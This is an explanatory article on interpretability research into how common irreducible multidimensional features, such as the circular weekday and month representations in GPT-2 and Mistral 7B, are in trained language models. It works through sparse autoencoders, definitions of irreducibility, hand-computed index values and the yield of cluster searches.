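# How common irreducible multidimensional features are in trained language models

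## The question and the ideas it depends on

A language model turns each word or word fragment of a text into a long list of numbers, which it updates layer by layer. Interpretability researchers, who study what models compute internally, try to sort these numbers into features, which are properties of the text that the model represents, such as "this is French" or "this is a day of the week". Most of their methods assume that each feature occupies a single direction, with one number for its strength. Some features seem to need more than one number. An irreducible multidimensional feature needs two or more and can't be split into simpler features that vary independently or never occur together. The standard example is the day of the week, because several models place the seven days around a circle, with Sunday beside Monday. Nobody yet knows how many such features a trained model contains.

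In *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, Engels, Liao and colleagues (2024) made the first systematic search for irreducible multidimensional features, using GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. They found circles for the days of the week and the months of the year in both models, and a third in GPT-2 for the years of the twentieth century. When they altered the day and month circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, the models gave correspondingly different answers to questions such as which day falls two days after Monday. They wrote in the discussion that it "is unclear why we did not find more interpretable multi-dimensional features."

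They offered four possible reasons for the short list of finds. The search may have succeeded more often than they could tell, since some candidates scored well on their tests but had no meaning they could identify. Most multidimensional features may need three or more dimensions, while the search looked at two-dimensional slices. The search tool breaks features into pieces, and the clustering step that regroups those pieces may be too weak to reassemble some features. Or there may be few such features. The short list would be an undercount under any of the first three explanations and nearly complete under the fourth.

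Later work supports different answers. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, call curved structures "ubiquitous" in language models and show them for age, temperature and colour as well as for days. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, report as a rival explanation for the circles that compressing twelve correlated one-dimensional features into a layer produces a similar shape. If language models form the circles this way, even the known cases may not count as irreducible.

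### Activations, features and superposition

An activation is the vector of numbers that a model holds at one layer for one token (a word or word fragment). It has 768 entries in GPT-2 small and 4,096 in Mistral 7B. Engels and colleagues define a feature as a function that assigns one or more numbers to each input that has a certain property. The feature is active on those inputs, and its sparsity is the share of all inputs on which it is inactive. For example, a function that maps each whole-number token to its place on a line is a one-dimensional feature. If such tokens make up 1% of the text, its sparsity is 0.99.

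The linear representation hypothesis is the usual account of how activations represent features. Most later work starts from the version in *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), in which each feature has a direction and an activation is the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by that feature's value. The paper also studies superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The directions then have to overlap, so reading one feature picks up interference from others. When few features are active at a time, a nonlinear step can filter out most of this interference.

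Shi and colleagues work through an example with three features in two dimensions. The feature directions, (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), are 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is active, with value 2, the activation is (2, 0). Its dot products with the three directions are 2, −1 and −1. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, turns these into 2, 0 and 0, which are the correct feature values. If only the first two features are active, both with value 2, the activation is (1, 1.73) and the dot products are 1, 1 and −2. The ReLU turns these into 1, 1 and 0, which identifies the right features but at half their strength. If all three features are equally active, their directions cancel and the activation is (0, 0), the same as when no feature is active.

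### How a sparse autoencoder works

In a real model nobody knows the directions in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) estimates them. It is a small network that learns to rebuild activations from a few active units out of a very large set. Its encoder turns an activation h into a longer list

z = ReLU(Uh + b),

and each entry of z is a latent. Its decoder then rebuilds the activation as

ĥ = Dz + c.

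Each latent's column of D is its decoder direction, the vector it adds to the rebuilt activation when active. Training adjusts U, D, b and c to minimise the squared error between h and ĥ plus a penalty λ for each active latent, which makes the code sparse. In practice, the penalty uses a smoother stand-in for the number of active latents.

If an SAE uses the three directions above as both encoder and decoder, with b and c at zero and λ at 0.1, the activation (2, 0) switches on one latent. The SAE rebuilds this activation exactly, and the loss is 0.1. The activation (1, 1.73) switches on two latents, which rebuild it as (0.5, 0.87), so the squared error is 1 and the loss is 1.2. Training lowers the average loss over a large sample of activations. For Mistral 7B, Engels and colleagues used more than a billion tokens and gave each SAE 65,536 latents.

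This objective does not refer to the model's features, so a latent is only a candidate until further evidence shows that it matches a feature. Each latent supplies one direction and one number, so no single latent can represent a whole two-dimensional feature. An SAE has to use several latents to represent a circle, and anyone looking for the circle has to work out which latents belong together.

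### The multidimensional superposition hypothesis

Engels and colleagues keep the idea of a sum and let each term be wider. On their hypothesis, an activation x is a sum of many sparse features, far more than the activation has dimensions, where each feature is irreducible and has a small number of dimensions of its own:

x = Σ Vᵢ fᵢ

Here fᵢ is the short list of values that feature i takes on the input, all zero when the feature is inactive. Vᵢ is a matrix whose columns span the part of activation space that the feature uses. For an idealised weekday feature, f could be the point (cos 2πk/7, sin 2πk/7), with k running from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday. Monday is (1, 0) and Tuesday is about (0.62, 0.78), so on a Tuesday token the feature contributes about 0.62 times the first column of V plus 0.78 times the second. If every fᵢ is a single number, the formula reduces to the one-dimensional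 version.

The hypothesis has two further conditions. The subspaces of different features must be nearly orthogonal, meaning that the dot product of unit vectors from two different subspaces never exceeds some small δ. The features must also be statistically independent of each other on the inputs where they are active together.

There is a theoretical reason to expect multidimensional features to be rare, because allowing features more dimensions reduces the number guaranteed to fit in a model's space. A space of d dimensions has room for at least e^(Cdδ²) nearly orthogonal single directions, for some constant C. If features may have up to m dimensions, the number that Engels and colleagues can guarantee falls to (1/m)·e^(C(d/m²)δ²). Raising m from one to two divides the exponent by four. They infer that a model will use extra dimensions only for what needs them. This inference is loose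 because the calculation assumes that every feature has the maximum number of dimensions, when most might have one. The formula is also a lower bound, and their upper bound is exponentially larger, so the true reduction could be much smaller.

### Nonlinear, multidimensional and curved

The first title of the Engels paper suggested that the circles refute linearity. Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder who co-wrote *Toy Models of Superposition*, addressed this in a July 2024 note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, "What is a Linear Representation? What is a Multidimensional Feature?". Olah wrote that the earlier definition had combined two claims: that features are one-dimensional, and that they are linear in the mathematical sense, meaning that they combine by addition and become more intense by scaling. He thought the second claim was much deeper, because most interpretability methods could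 handle multidimensional features with little change, whereas a failure of addition and scaling would reopen basic questions about how to interpret a model's weights. Engels and colleagues later retitled their paper *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, which is the claim their circles support.

*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024) describes a different kind of feature, one that breaks the second claim. Róbert Csordás and colleagues trained small recurrent networks, an older design than the transformers behind current language models, to memorise a sequence of tokens and repeat it. The smallest networks, with 48 or 64 hidden units, stored the token at each position by magnitude instead of direction. These representations are layered like an onion, and any direction cuts through several layers, so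 no linear subspace isolates one position. Networks with 128 or more units learned separate linear subspaces. This shows that nonlinear features can exist, but in a setting very different from GPT-2 or Mistral.

The weekday circle lies in a plane, which is a linear object. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) explain that a one-dimensional feature corresponds to a line through the origin and a k-dimensional feature to a k-dimensional subspace, and that every invertible linear map preserves both. The confusion persisted after the retitling. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) still lists the day and month circles among the counterexamples to linear representation, while Shi and colleagues point out that the circular subspaces are linear. Both groups accept that the circles exist but disagree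 about what "linear" means.

A feature manifold is a curved, low-dimensional shape in activation space on which the values of one concept lie. Its intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on it, which can be smaller than the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that contains it. For a circle, these are one and two. A curve that twists still has intrinsic dimension one but may need a subspace of five or ten dimensions to contain it, so a search of two-dimensional slices can miss it. Bhalla and colleagues describe activations as sums of points on such shapes, with a single direction as the simplest case, but they do not claim that real networks fit this description. They also admit that they use the word "manifold" partly by convention and partly in the hope that it applies, because nobody has shown that real activations meet the strict mathematical definition.

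A feature can be curved and still linear in Olah's sense, but linearity restricts the shapes it can take. If scaling changes only intensity, every point on the manifold extends into a ray from the origin, and changing the meaning requires changing the angle. GPT-2's weekday circle roughly fits this description. Engels and colleagues found that the leading direction of variation in the weekday latents tracks intensity, so the whole figure is closer to a cone than to a flat ring.

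The remaining question is when to call something one multidimensional feature rather than several one-dimensional features that occur together. Olah suggested using continuity as evidence. If a model represents midnight on Tuesday between Tuesday and Wednesday, a single continuous feature is the more natural description. Engels and colleagues tested phrases such as "very early on Monday" in Mistral 7B and found that their representations shifted towards the neighbouring day. This supports continuity for weekdays, but only in one model and with one kind of phrase.

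### A share of what?

One genuinely circular feature is enough to refute the claim that all features are one-dimensional, but measuring how common such features are requires a denominator. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) separates two candidates: M, the total number of features in a model's dictionary, and K, the largest number needed to describe any one input. Features that make up a small fraction of M can make up much of K if the model uses them constantly.

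A hypothetical example shows how much the answers can differ. Suppose a layer has 10,000 features, of which 100 are circles and the rest are one-dimensional. An SAE uses one latent for each one-dimensional feature and twenty for each circle. Clustering puts each circle's latents in one cluster and the remaining latents in groups of ten. A typical token has fifty active features, five of them circles, and an active circle accounts for four times as much variance as an active one-dimensional feature. A researcher tests twenty concepts that seem likely to be cyclic and finds that twelve are circles.

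| Denominator | Count | Share that is multidimensional |
|---|---|---|
| All features | 100 of 10,000 | 1% |
| Clusters of latents | 100 of 1,090 | 9% |
| Active features on a token | 5 of 50 | 10% |
| SAE latents | 2,000 of 11,900 | 17% |
| Variance explained | 20 of 65 units | 31% |
| Concepts chosen in advance | 12 of 20 | 60% |

In real measurements, most of these denominators also depend on the tool or on the person using it. When Engels and colleagues fitted SAEs of different sizes to the same artificial circle, one with two latents used both on every point, while one with ten spread them around the rim and used only some at a time. Shi and colleagues cite a more extreme case from work by Dan Braun and colleagues, in which an ordinary SAE used 593 latents for a cluster around one high-variance direction and an SAE with a different training objective used two. Disrupting that direction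 after the first token barely changed the model's output, so a share per latent or per unit of variance can give great weight to something that hardly affects what the model does.

The cleanest denominator for measuring how common these features are would be the total number of features in a model, but nobody knows that number. An SAE with 13 million latents, trained on one of Anthropic's Claude models, had latents for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but Claude could also answer questions about small coffee shops and street intersections there. Olah estimated from this that the model had at least a hundred times as many additional features, most of them very rare and perhaps impossible to resolve. Nobody knows whether those additional features are mostly one-dimensional.

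The direct result of a search is its yield, the number of confirmed irreducible features divided by the number of candidates examined. Prevalence is the true share of a model's features that are irreducible and multidimensional, for a stated way of counting features. Estimating prevalence from yield requires estimates of how many confirmed features are false positives and of the search's sensitivity, the share of real cases it would have detected.

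## When a multidimensional feature counts as irreducible

Counting irreducible features requires a rule for recognising one. The usual rule is a statistical one from *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2025). It depends only on the cloud of points that a feature's values form over the inputs where the feature is active. It does not depend on what the points mean, what order they come in or whether the model uses them.

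### Separable features and mixtures

Take a feature f with two or more dimensions. Rotate its values, shift them if necessary, and cut the resulting coordinates into two groups, a and b:

Rf + c = (a, b)

Here R is the rotation (reflections also count) and c is the shift. The feature is reducible if some choice of R, c and cutting point makes the distribution of (a, b) either separable or a mixture. It is separable if

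p(a, b) = p(a) p(b),

which means that a and b are statistically independent. It is a mixture if

p(a, b) = w p₁(a) δ(b) + (1 − w) p₂(a, b),

where w lies between 0 and 1 and the two terms never overlap. The symbol δ(b) puts all of the first term's probability at b = 0. So a share w of the points lies in a flat set with fewer dimensions than the feature, and the rest lies elsewhere. For a two-dimensional feature the flat set is a line. A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift satisfies either condition.

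Engels and colleagues suggest the latitude and longitude of place names as an example of a separable feature. The two always occur together because every place has both. But if a place's latitude gives no information about its longitude, the pair is two one-dimensional features that occur on the same inputs. The definition allows for a rotation because a model might store the map at an angle. The raw coordinates would then be correlated, and the independence of latitude and longitude would show only after rotating the axes back.

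Their example of a mixture is dog breed stored as a one-hot code, in which each breed has its own coordinate that is 1 for that breed and 0 for all others. The poodle coordinate, b, is 1 on poodle tokens and 0 on tokens about other breeds, so the points for other breeds lie in a subspace without the poodle dimension. No token belongs to both groups, so "poodle" can be separated as its own feature, and the same step can then be repeated for the next breed.

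### The two indices

Real data rarely satisfy these equations exactly, so Engels and colleagues replaced each condition with a number. The separability index is

S(f) = min I(a; b),

where the minimum runs over all rotations and I is mutual information, the number of bits that one part gives about the other. It is zero only when the parts are independent, so a low index means that the feature is close to separable.

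The mixture index measures how much of the cloud fits in one thin band:

M(f) = max P( |v·f + c| < ε √E[(v·f + c)²] )

In two dimensions, v and c define a line, and v·f + c is proportional to a point's distance from it. The square root is the typical distance of all the points from that line. The index is therefore the largest share of points that lie closer to a single line than ε times the typical distance. Engels and colleagues used ε = 0.1 for the days of the week. A high index means the feature resembles a mixture.

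*Notes on Geometry Papers*, a researcher's reading notes on this literature, gives the example of a two-dimensional feature that lies mostly along one axis on 60% of its tokens and mostly along the other on the remaining 40%. If v points along the second axis, v·f is close to zero for 60% of the tokens, and the index is about 0.60.

Engels and colleagues compute both indices only in two dimensions. They estimate mutual information on a grid and try 1,000 angles to find the lowest value. They find the best band by gradient descent.

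### Four shapes worked by hand

For simple shapes, pencil and paper are enough to find both indices, and the results show what each one can and can't detect.

Any two-dimensional Gaussian cloud has axes along which its coordinates are independent, so S is 0 and the cloud is separable. The band that holds the most points runs through the centre. With ε = 0.1, it holds the 8.0% of points that lie within a tenth of a standard deviation of its centre line. This mixture index is very low, so on that index alone the cloud would be a strong candidate for an irreducible feature.

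A one-hot code represents three equally common breeds as (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The entries always sum to 1, so the three points lie in a plane, where they form an equilateral triangle. A line through two corners contains two thirds of the points, so M is 66.7%. With ten breeds, a hyperplane through nine of the corners would contain nine tenths. The separability index misses this case because the two coordinates always share at least 0.92 bits of information, a minimum reached when one axis runs along a side of the triangle.

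A uniform circle consists of the points (cos θ, sin θ), with every angle θ equally likely. Its two coordinates are uncorrelated but strongly dependent. For example, if the first is 1, the second must be 0. For an ideal circle, the mutual information between the coordinates is infinite, because knowing one narrows the other to at most two exact values. It is finite when computed on a grid. The circle is not a mixture either, because a line meets it in at most two points, which have zero probability.

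The mixture index of the circle is still not zero, because a band has some width. For a vertical line through the centre, the typical distance is √½, or 0.707. With ε = 0.1 the band holds the points with |cos θ| below 0.0707, and their share is (2/π) arcsin(0.0707), or 4.5%. A line near the rim does much better. For a vertical line at position x₀ the condition becomes

|cos θ − x₀| < 0.1 √(½ + x₀²).

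The best choice puts the outer edge of the band exactly on the edge of the circle. The band is then centered at x₀ = 0.887, extends 0.113 on each side, and covers positions from 0.773 to 1. It contains a 78.7-degree arc, 39.4 degrees on either side of the horizontal axis, which holds 21.9% of the points. These points share a band because a short arc of a circle is nearly straight, not because they represent a separate feature. So even a perfect circle has a mixture index of about 22% at this setting.

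*Seven equally spaced points* on a circle represent an idealised week in which every day is equally common. A line through any two points holds 2/7 (28.6%) of the probability, and no line passes through three. The other five days lie off the line, so the mixture condition holds exactly and the set is reducible under the strict definition. The soft index at ε = 0.1 is also 2/7, because its band is at most about 0.23 of the radius wide and three neighbouring days span at least 0.38. The separability index is 1.95 bits.

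The table shows how these results change with ε. The last row gives the values Engels and colleagues measured for the weekday cluster in GPT-2, on the plane where its circle is clearest.

| Shape | Separability index (bits) | Mixture index, ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 | Strict definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0 | 0.8% | 8.0% | 15.9% | Reducible (separable) |
| Three breeds, one-hot | 0.92 | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% | Reducible (mixture) |
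| Seven equal points | 1.95 | 28.6% | 28.6% | 42.9% | Reducible (mixture) |
| Uniform circle | Infinite | 7.0% | 21.9% | 30.4% | Irreducible |
| Weekdays in GPT-2, measured | 0.95 | – | 47.5% | – | – |

The three dog breeds also show a limit of any test that uses only the distribution. Three equally spaced points on a circle form an equilateral triangle, so a cycle of morning, afternoon and evening could produce exactly the same cloud as three unrelated breeds, and no threshold on either index would tell them apart. With seven values the two cases differ, since a one-hot code for seven breeds needs six dimensions and a weekly cycle needs two. But if the days were equally frequent, both indices would still be the same if a model placed them around its circle in a different order, such as Monday, Thursday, Sunday, Wednesday and so on.

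### What this means for days of the week

The seven-point case matters because the weekday representations that Engels and colleagues found are clustered. They describe the days as lying at the corners of a heptagon, with nothing between neighbours. If each cluster were a single point, the weekday feature, the best-known irreducible feature, would be reducible by their own definition.

The classification changes from reducible to irreducible if we treat the clumps as samples from a smooth cloud. If we blur each of the seven points slightly in every direction, no line holds any positive share of the probability. The cloud isn't separable either, so it is irreducible. But the same blur, however small, also makes the three dog breeds irreducible. Under the strict definition, one cloud can therefore be reducible and another irreducible even when no experiment could distinguish them.

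More generally, the definition taken literally makes every multidimensional feature of every language model reducible, so the prevalence of irreducible ones is zero. A language model has a finite vocabulary and a limited context, so it has finitely many possible inputs, and each of its features takes finitely many values. Some line therefore passes through one of those values and misses all the others, which satisfies the mixture condition. Engels and colleagues say that the conditions may not hold precisely in practice and that the indices allow for degrees. In effect, whether a feature counts as irreducible depends entirely on the indices.

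By the indices, the measured weekday cloud is less clear-cut than its plot suggests. Its mixture index is 47.5%, meaning that nearly half of the points fit in one thin band. That is more than twice the index of a perfect circle and roughly midway between those of seven equal points and the three-breed code. Two things could raise the index without changing the underlying shape. Weak activations probably gather near the middle of the plot, where a single band can catch points from several days. Texts also mention some days more often than others. If two days supplied 25% of the tokens each and the other five supplied 10% each, the line through the two common days would hold 50% of the points, even with all seven days still in their places on the heptagon.

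Engels and colleagues consider GPT-2's days-of-the-week cluster more likely to be irreducible because it has a lower mixture index and a higher separability index than the model's typical clusters. This is a reasonable way to pick candidates, but it shows only that the cluster is unusual in GPT-2, not that it meets an independent standard for irreducibility.

### Positions between the days

Finding meaningful positions between the clumps would strengthen the case. Olah proposed this kind of continuity as evidence in the note for Anthropic. Engels and colleagues tested phrases such as "very early on Monday" by projecting Mistral 7B's activations at layer 30 of 32 onto the plane in which the activations for plain day names vary most. "Very early" moved each day towards the previous one, and "very late" moved it towards the next. Phrases with "morning" and "evening" gave similar results.

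Ordinary text also produced a few intermediate points on the circles found from Mistral's SAE latents. "Weekend" lay between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" lay between December and January. The corresponding GPT-2 circles had no such points.

These results count against the view that the model represents the days of the week as seven unrelated labels. In a pure one-hot code, a position halfway between Monday and Tuesday has no meaning. If the model can use such positions, the circle carries information about time that a list of days doesn't.

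The evidence is suggestive, but two one-dimensional features could also explain it. "Very late on Monday" might partly activate a Monday feature and partly activate a Tuesday feature, and their sum would also fall between the two days. The plot can hardly distinguish these explanations, because an equal blend of two neighbouring days lies on the straight line between them, at 90% of the circle's radius, which in a noisy plot looks much like a point on the rim. Olah's note is also compatible with this alternative, since it describes a multidimensional feature as something like an infinite collection of one-dimensional ones. The experiment also only plotted activations and did not test whether the model treats an intermediate position as an intermediate time.

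Engels and colleagues note that their definition doesn't require a feature to be continuous, though continuity would lower the mixture index. The size of the drop depends on how often text refers to values between the discrete points. If 10% of weekday tokens were spread evenly around the circle and the other 90% stayed at the seven points, the index would fall only from 28.6% to about 28%. A model could represent the week as fully continuous and score almost the same as one with seven fixed points, because people seldom write about times between those points, such as early Tuesday morning.

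### A definition based on what the model computes

In an appendix, Engels and colleagues set out a different definition, which asks what the model does with a subspace instead of how the points are distributed in it. It starts from a set of prompts, such as their 49 questions of the form "Two days from Monday is". Write M for the rest of the model, from the chosen layer to its output scores, and h for the result of interest, such as the day with the highest score. A projection P, which picks out one subspace, is a representation space if

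h(M((I − P)x + Px′)) = h(M(x′))

for every pair of activations x and x′ from the prompts. In words, take the activation from one prompt and replace only the part inside the subspace with the corresponding part from another prompt. If the model then always gives the second prompt's answer, the subspace contains everything that matters for the task.

The whole activation space always passes this test, so the definition also requires the representation space to be minimal, meaning that no representation space has fewer dimensions. The representation is multidimensional if a minimal space has two or more dimensions.

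The last step is to try splitting it. The space is reducible if it consists of two perpendicular representation spaces, P₁ and P₂, such that

h(M(P₁x) + M(P₂x)) = h(M(P₁x + P₂x)).

A representation splits into two parts when running the rest of the model on each part separately and adding the output scores gives the same answer as running it on both parts together. The later layers then don't need to combine the parts.

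This definition is closer to what many people mean by a unit of computation, and it doesn't depend on how often Mondays occur or on the width of a band. Engels and colleagues did not use it for their search because it requires a specific set of prompts. Someone has to suspect that days of the week are worth testing before writing questions about them, so this definition can't be used to find unknown features automatically. The statistical definition requires only a cloud of points, so a program can apply it to thousands of candidates.

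The computational definition also has problems of its own. Because P₁ and P₂ must each be representation spaces, a minimal space can never be reducible: either part would be a smaller space that does the whole job. Dropping that requirement gives a more useful test, but one that can disagree with the statistical definition about the circle itself. Suppose later layers score each day g by how closely its angle matches the current angle θ. The score is

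cos(θ − 2πg/7) = cos θ cos(2πg/7) + sin θ sin(2πg/7).

The first term uses only the first coordinate, and the second term uses only the second. Computing them separately and adding the scores gives exactly the right answer, so the circle splits even though its coordinates are strongly dependent. Real models have nonlinear layers, so experiments are needed to determine whether their circles would split.

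The intervention experiments on the weekday circle nearly match the test for a representation space, but they treat the rest of the activation differently. The definition leaves it unchanged, while Engels and colleagues replaced it with its average over all the prompts, because the model might hold other copies of the day that would interfere. A model with such copies could fail the definition's test while relying heavily on its circle.

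### Where to draw the line

Searches have therefore relied on the statistical definition, whose results depend on the text as well as the model. In the map example, suppose a corpus mentions places spread evenly over a rectangle, and a model stores each one by latitude and longitude. The two coordinates are independent, so location is separable. If the south-western quarter were ocean and no text mentioned a place there, every southern place would be in the east, and the coordinates would share 0.25 bits of information. The remaining L-shape isn't separable under any rotation, and no line holds a positive share of it, so location would be irreducible under the strict definition for a smooth cloud, even though the model could store every remaining place exactly as before.

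Latitude and longitude are unlikely to be independent in any real corpus, because places cluster on continents and writers mention some regions far more than others. The pair is the standard example of a separable feature, but it is probably separable only to a degree.

Any threshold for calling a feature irreducible is a choice, and Engels and colleagues did not set one, though their comments on artificial test clouds suggest a rough scale. They describe a cloud with 17.8% of its points in the best band as unlikely to be a mixture and one with 25.9% as likely to be one, and they treat less than 0.5 bits as a sign of separability. By the same standard, the weekday cluster, at 47.5%, would likely be a mixture if the bands were equally thin. They also label the 25.9% cloud inconsistently, as "irreducible" in the heading above it but as likely both separable and a mixture in the caption below.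 They acknowledge in their limitations that the indices return "a possibly subjective 'degree' of reducibility".

The choice of cutoffs has a large effect on the count. Suppose a search requires at least 0.5 bits on the separability index, with ε at 0.1, and varies only the limit on the mixture index. With a limit of 25%, the ideal circle is the only shape in the table that passes. At 30% the seven equal points also pass, and at 50% so do GPT-2's actual weekdays. At 70% the three dog breeds pass too, even though a one-hot code for breeds was the original example of what the definition should exclude. A limit between about 48% and 66% would sort these cases as most researchers would want, but they could choose it only because they already know the desired answer. For an unfamiliar cluster with an index of 55%, the definition gives no basis for deciding whether to count it.

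Engels and colleagues largely avoided the problem by ranking clusters on the product of the separability index and one minus the mixture index. The weekday plane scores 0.50 and the three-breed code scores 0.31. Researchers can use such a ranking to decide which clusters to inspect first, but it has no cutoff for what to count, so the number of features they find also depends on which clusters they inspect and what they recognise in them.

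## What searches over clusters of autoencoder latents have found

Engels and colleagues looked through about 2,500 clusters of SAE latents in two models and recognised five circles. Later work has reported few comparable counts, so estimates of how common irreducible features are still rely heavily on this search. What the five circles imply depends on how the researchers formed the clusters and on what a person could recognise in them.

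### From latents to a plot

The search starts with a trained SAE and compares its latents by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions. The similarity is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Latents that add similar vectors to the activation have a high similarity, even if they are active on different tokens.

The next step is to group similar latents. For GPT-2 small, Engels and colleagues used spectral clustering, which splits a network of similarities into a preset number of groups, here 1,000, while cutting as little similarity as possible. They found this difficult for Mistral 7B, whose SAE has 65,536 latents and therefore a similarity table with 4.3 billion entries, about seven times as many as GPT-2's. For that model they used a simpler method, linking each latent to its two nearest neighbours, deleting links with a cosine below 0.5,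 and treating each group that remained connected as a cluster.

They then rebuilt the model's activations from one cluster at a time. If a "Tuesday" token activates 60 latents, three of which belong to the weekday cluster, the reconstruction keeps those three and sets the other 57 to zero. This removes whatever else the model represents about the token. They skipped tokens on which no latent in the cluster was active.

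The result is a cloud of points in which each point still has 768 or 4,096 coordinates. To view it, Engels and colleagues found its principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the points vary along them. They then plotted the points on pairs of components and looked for shapes. The circles usually appeared in the second and third components, because the first tracked intensity. A program can replace this visual inspection by computing the separability and mixture indices for each plot.

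### Why a feature should end up in one cluster

Engels and colleagues justify the clustering step by considering how an SAE would represent a two-dimensional irreducible feature. If the SAE has exactly two latents for the feature, it must use both to reconstruct most points. Otherwise many points would lie on one line, and the feature would be a mixture. The two latents should therefore be active on nearly the same tokens and have a high Jaccard similarity, which is the number of tokens that activate both divided by the number that activate at least one. If the SAE has many latents for the feature, each may be active on only part of it, and the Jaccard similarity may be low. But with many directions in one plane, some must lie close together and have high cosine similarity. One of the two measures should therefore group the latents in either case. They expect the same in higher dimensions.

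By this argument, features that aren't mixtures should form clusters. Separable features can form clusters too, so the clusters then have to be tested for separability.

A larger gap is that the reported searches grouped latents only by cosine similarity. Two latents at right angles have a cosine similarity of zero, so these searches can miss the two-latent case, which the argument covers. The team also tried Jaccard similarity, but it didn't produce interesting clusters.

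Cosine similarity also links only the neighbours on a circle. If seven latents are evenly spaced around a weekday circle, neighbouring directions are 51 degrees apart and have a cosine of 0.62, which is above the 0.5 threshold for Mistral. Latents three days apart have a cosine of −0.90, so the cluster holds together only because each latent connects to the next. With five evenly spaced latents, neighbours have a cosine of 0.31, and the method would separate all five. Real decoder directions don't lie exactly in one plane. A component that all the days share raises the similarities, and a component specific to each day lowers them.

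Higher-dimensional features need more latents to stay connected. If twelve latents are spread as widely as possible over a sphere, each is 63 degrees from its nearest neighbours. That gives a cosine similarity of 0.45, which is low enough that the Mistral method would delete every link between them.

Having too many latents can also split a feature across clusters. If an SAE had three almost identical latents for each weekday, the two nearest neighbours of every latent would be its near-copies, and the week would split into seven clusters of three. Engels and colleagues tested how sensitive the clusters were to the settings by varying k from 2 to 4 and the threshold from 0.1 to 1. Changing k made little difference to the weekday cluster. A low threshold merged it into one giant cluster and a high one broke it apart, but it stayed intact over a fairly wide middle range. The weekday result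 therefore doesn't depend on a precise choice of settings, though settings that suit weekdays may not suit other features.

Both clustering methods also put each latent in only one cluster. A latent for "May" could belong with both the months and words such as "might", but it can't be in both clusters. *Negative Results on Group SAEs*, a follow-up by one member of the team, raises the same problem for methods that learn groups during training. It also suggests that a model may have many more multidimensional structures than an SAE has latents.

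The procedure did work on artificial data. Engels and colleagues generated points on two circles in perpendicular planes of a ten-dimensional space and trained an SAE with 64 latents. Spectral clustering separated the latents by plane, and the reconstructions recovered both circles almost exactly. This was an easy test, because each point belonged to only one circle and the researchers told the algorithm to find two clusters.

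### Five circles in 2,500 clusters

Engels and colleagues found circular representations of days, months and twentieth-century years in GPT-2. In Mistral 7B, they found circles for days and months but no "other obviously interesting and clearly irreducible features." The yields below count each circle as a confirmed feature and each inspected cluster as a candidate.

| | GPT-2 small, layer 7 | Mistral 7B, layer 8 |
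|---|---|---|
| Latents | About 25,000 | 65,536 |
| Clusters | 1,000 | Roughly 2,700 |
| Clusters inspected | Roughly 500 | Roughly 2,000 |
| Circles found | 3 | 2 |
| Yield | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Exact 95% interval | 0.12% to 1.74% | 0.012% to 0.36% |

The intervals cover only sampling error. They give the range of underlying yields consistent with the counts, assuming the inspected clusters were a random sample and the researchers recognised every case in it. They don't account for features that the SAE missed, that the clustering split up, or that nobody could interpret.

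The GPT-2 sample wasn't random either, because the team plotted the 500 clusters whose latents had the highest average cosine similarity to one another. The yield therefore describes only that half of the clusters, and the other half could contain more or fewer circles.

Even if the upper ends of the intervals applied to every cluster, GPT-2's layer 7 would have only about 17 features that this search could recognise, and Mistral's layer 8 would have only about 10.

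The GPT-2 search found circles at six times the rate per cluster of the Mistral search, but five circles are too few to show that the models differ. If circles were equally common in both sets of clusters, three or more of the five would fall among GPT-2's clusters about 6% of the time. The two searches also used different clustering methods.

Engels and colleagues chose the number of clusters for GPT-2, so the share of inspected clusters that contained circles is partly arbitrary. If they had chosen 2,000 clusters, inspected half of them and found the same three circles, the share would have been 0.3%. Each model's count also comes from a single layer, out of 12 in GPT-2 small and 32 in Mistral 7B.

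The yield depends on a judgement about which clusters to count. One member of the team listed twelve GPT-2 clusters that might have interesting structure, including the three circles. Counting all twelve would raise the yield to 2.4%. Several of the other nine looked one-dimensional, such as those for the size of a number, "left" versus "right", and Republican versus Democrat. In a cluster of money amounts, one axis seemed to follow the cents and another the dollars, so these could be two separable features. Years appeared in two clusters, only one of which had a possible circle, so the clustering may have split a single concept.

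Even the interpretation of the weekday circle is open to dispute. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) presents evidence that the regions between the seven days don't represent meaningful intermediate times, though it doesn't claim the circular arrangement is spurious.

### The clusters that outranked the circles

The indices apply even to clusters that nobody knows how to interpret. After finding the circles by eye, Engels and colleagues computed both indices for all 1,000 GPT-2 clusters. They averaged the results over the planes formed by components 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 4, and 4 and 5. They then ranked the clusters by the separability index multiplied by one minus the mixture index.

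The cluster for days ranked 9th, the one for years 15th and the one for months 28th. Engels and colleagues wrote on their conference poster, "Our manually identified clusters score highly!" They do, and probably not by chance, since three clusters drawn at random would all rank in the top 28 only about once in 50,000 draws.

They also tried sorting the clusters on each index separately and scoring each cluster by the better of its two positions. Under this rule, the days ranked 8th and the years 12th, but the months fell to 105th. Examining only the top 100 clusters would have turned up all three circles under the earlier rule but missed the months under this one.

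Under the main rule, 25 clusters without a recognised multidimensional meaning rank above the months cluster, and eight of them rank above the days cluster. Engels and colleagues plotted only about the top ten clusters. When they coloured the points by the current token, every plotted cluster showed a clear pattern. Two clusters, labelled "such" and "B", also showed some grouping by the next token. Engels and colleagues suggested that these two might be belief states, in which a model represents its probabilities for several hidden states of the text as a position within a shape. For three hidden states, the shape is a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one state and whose interior points represent uncertainty.

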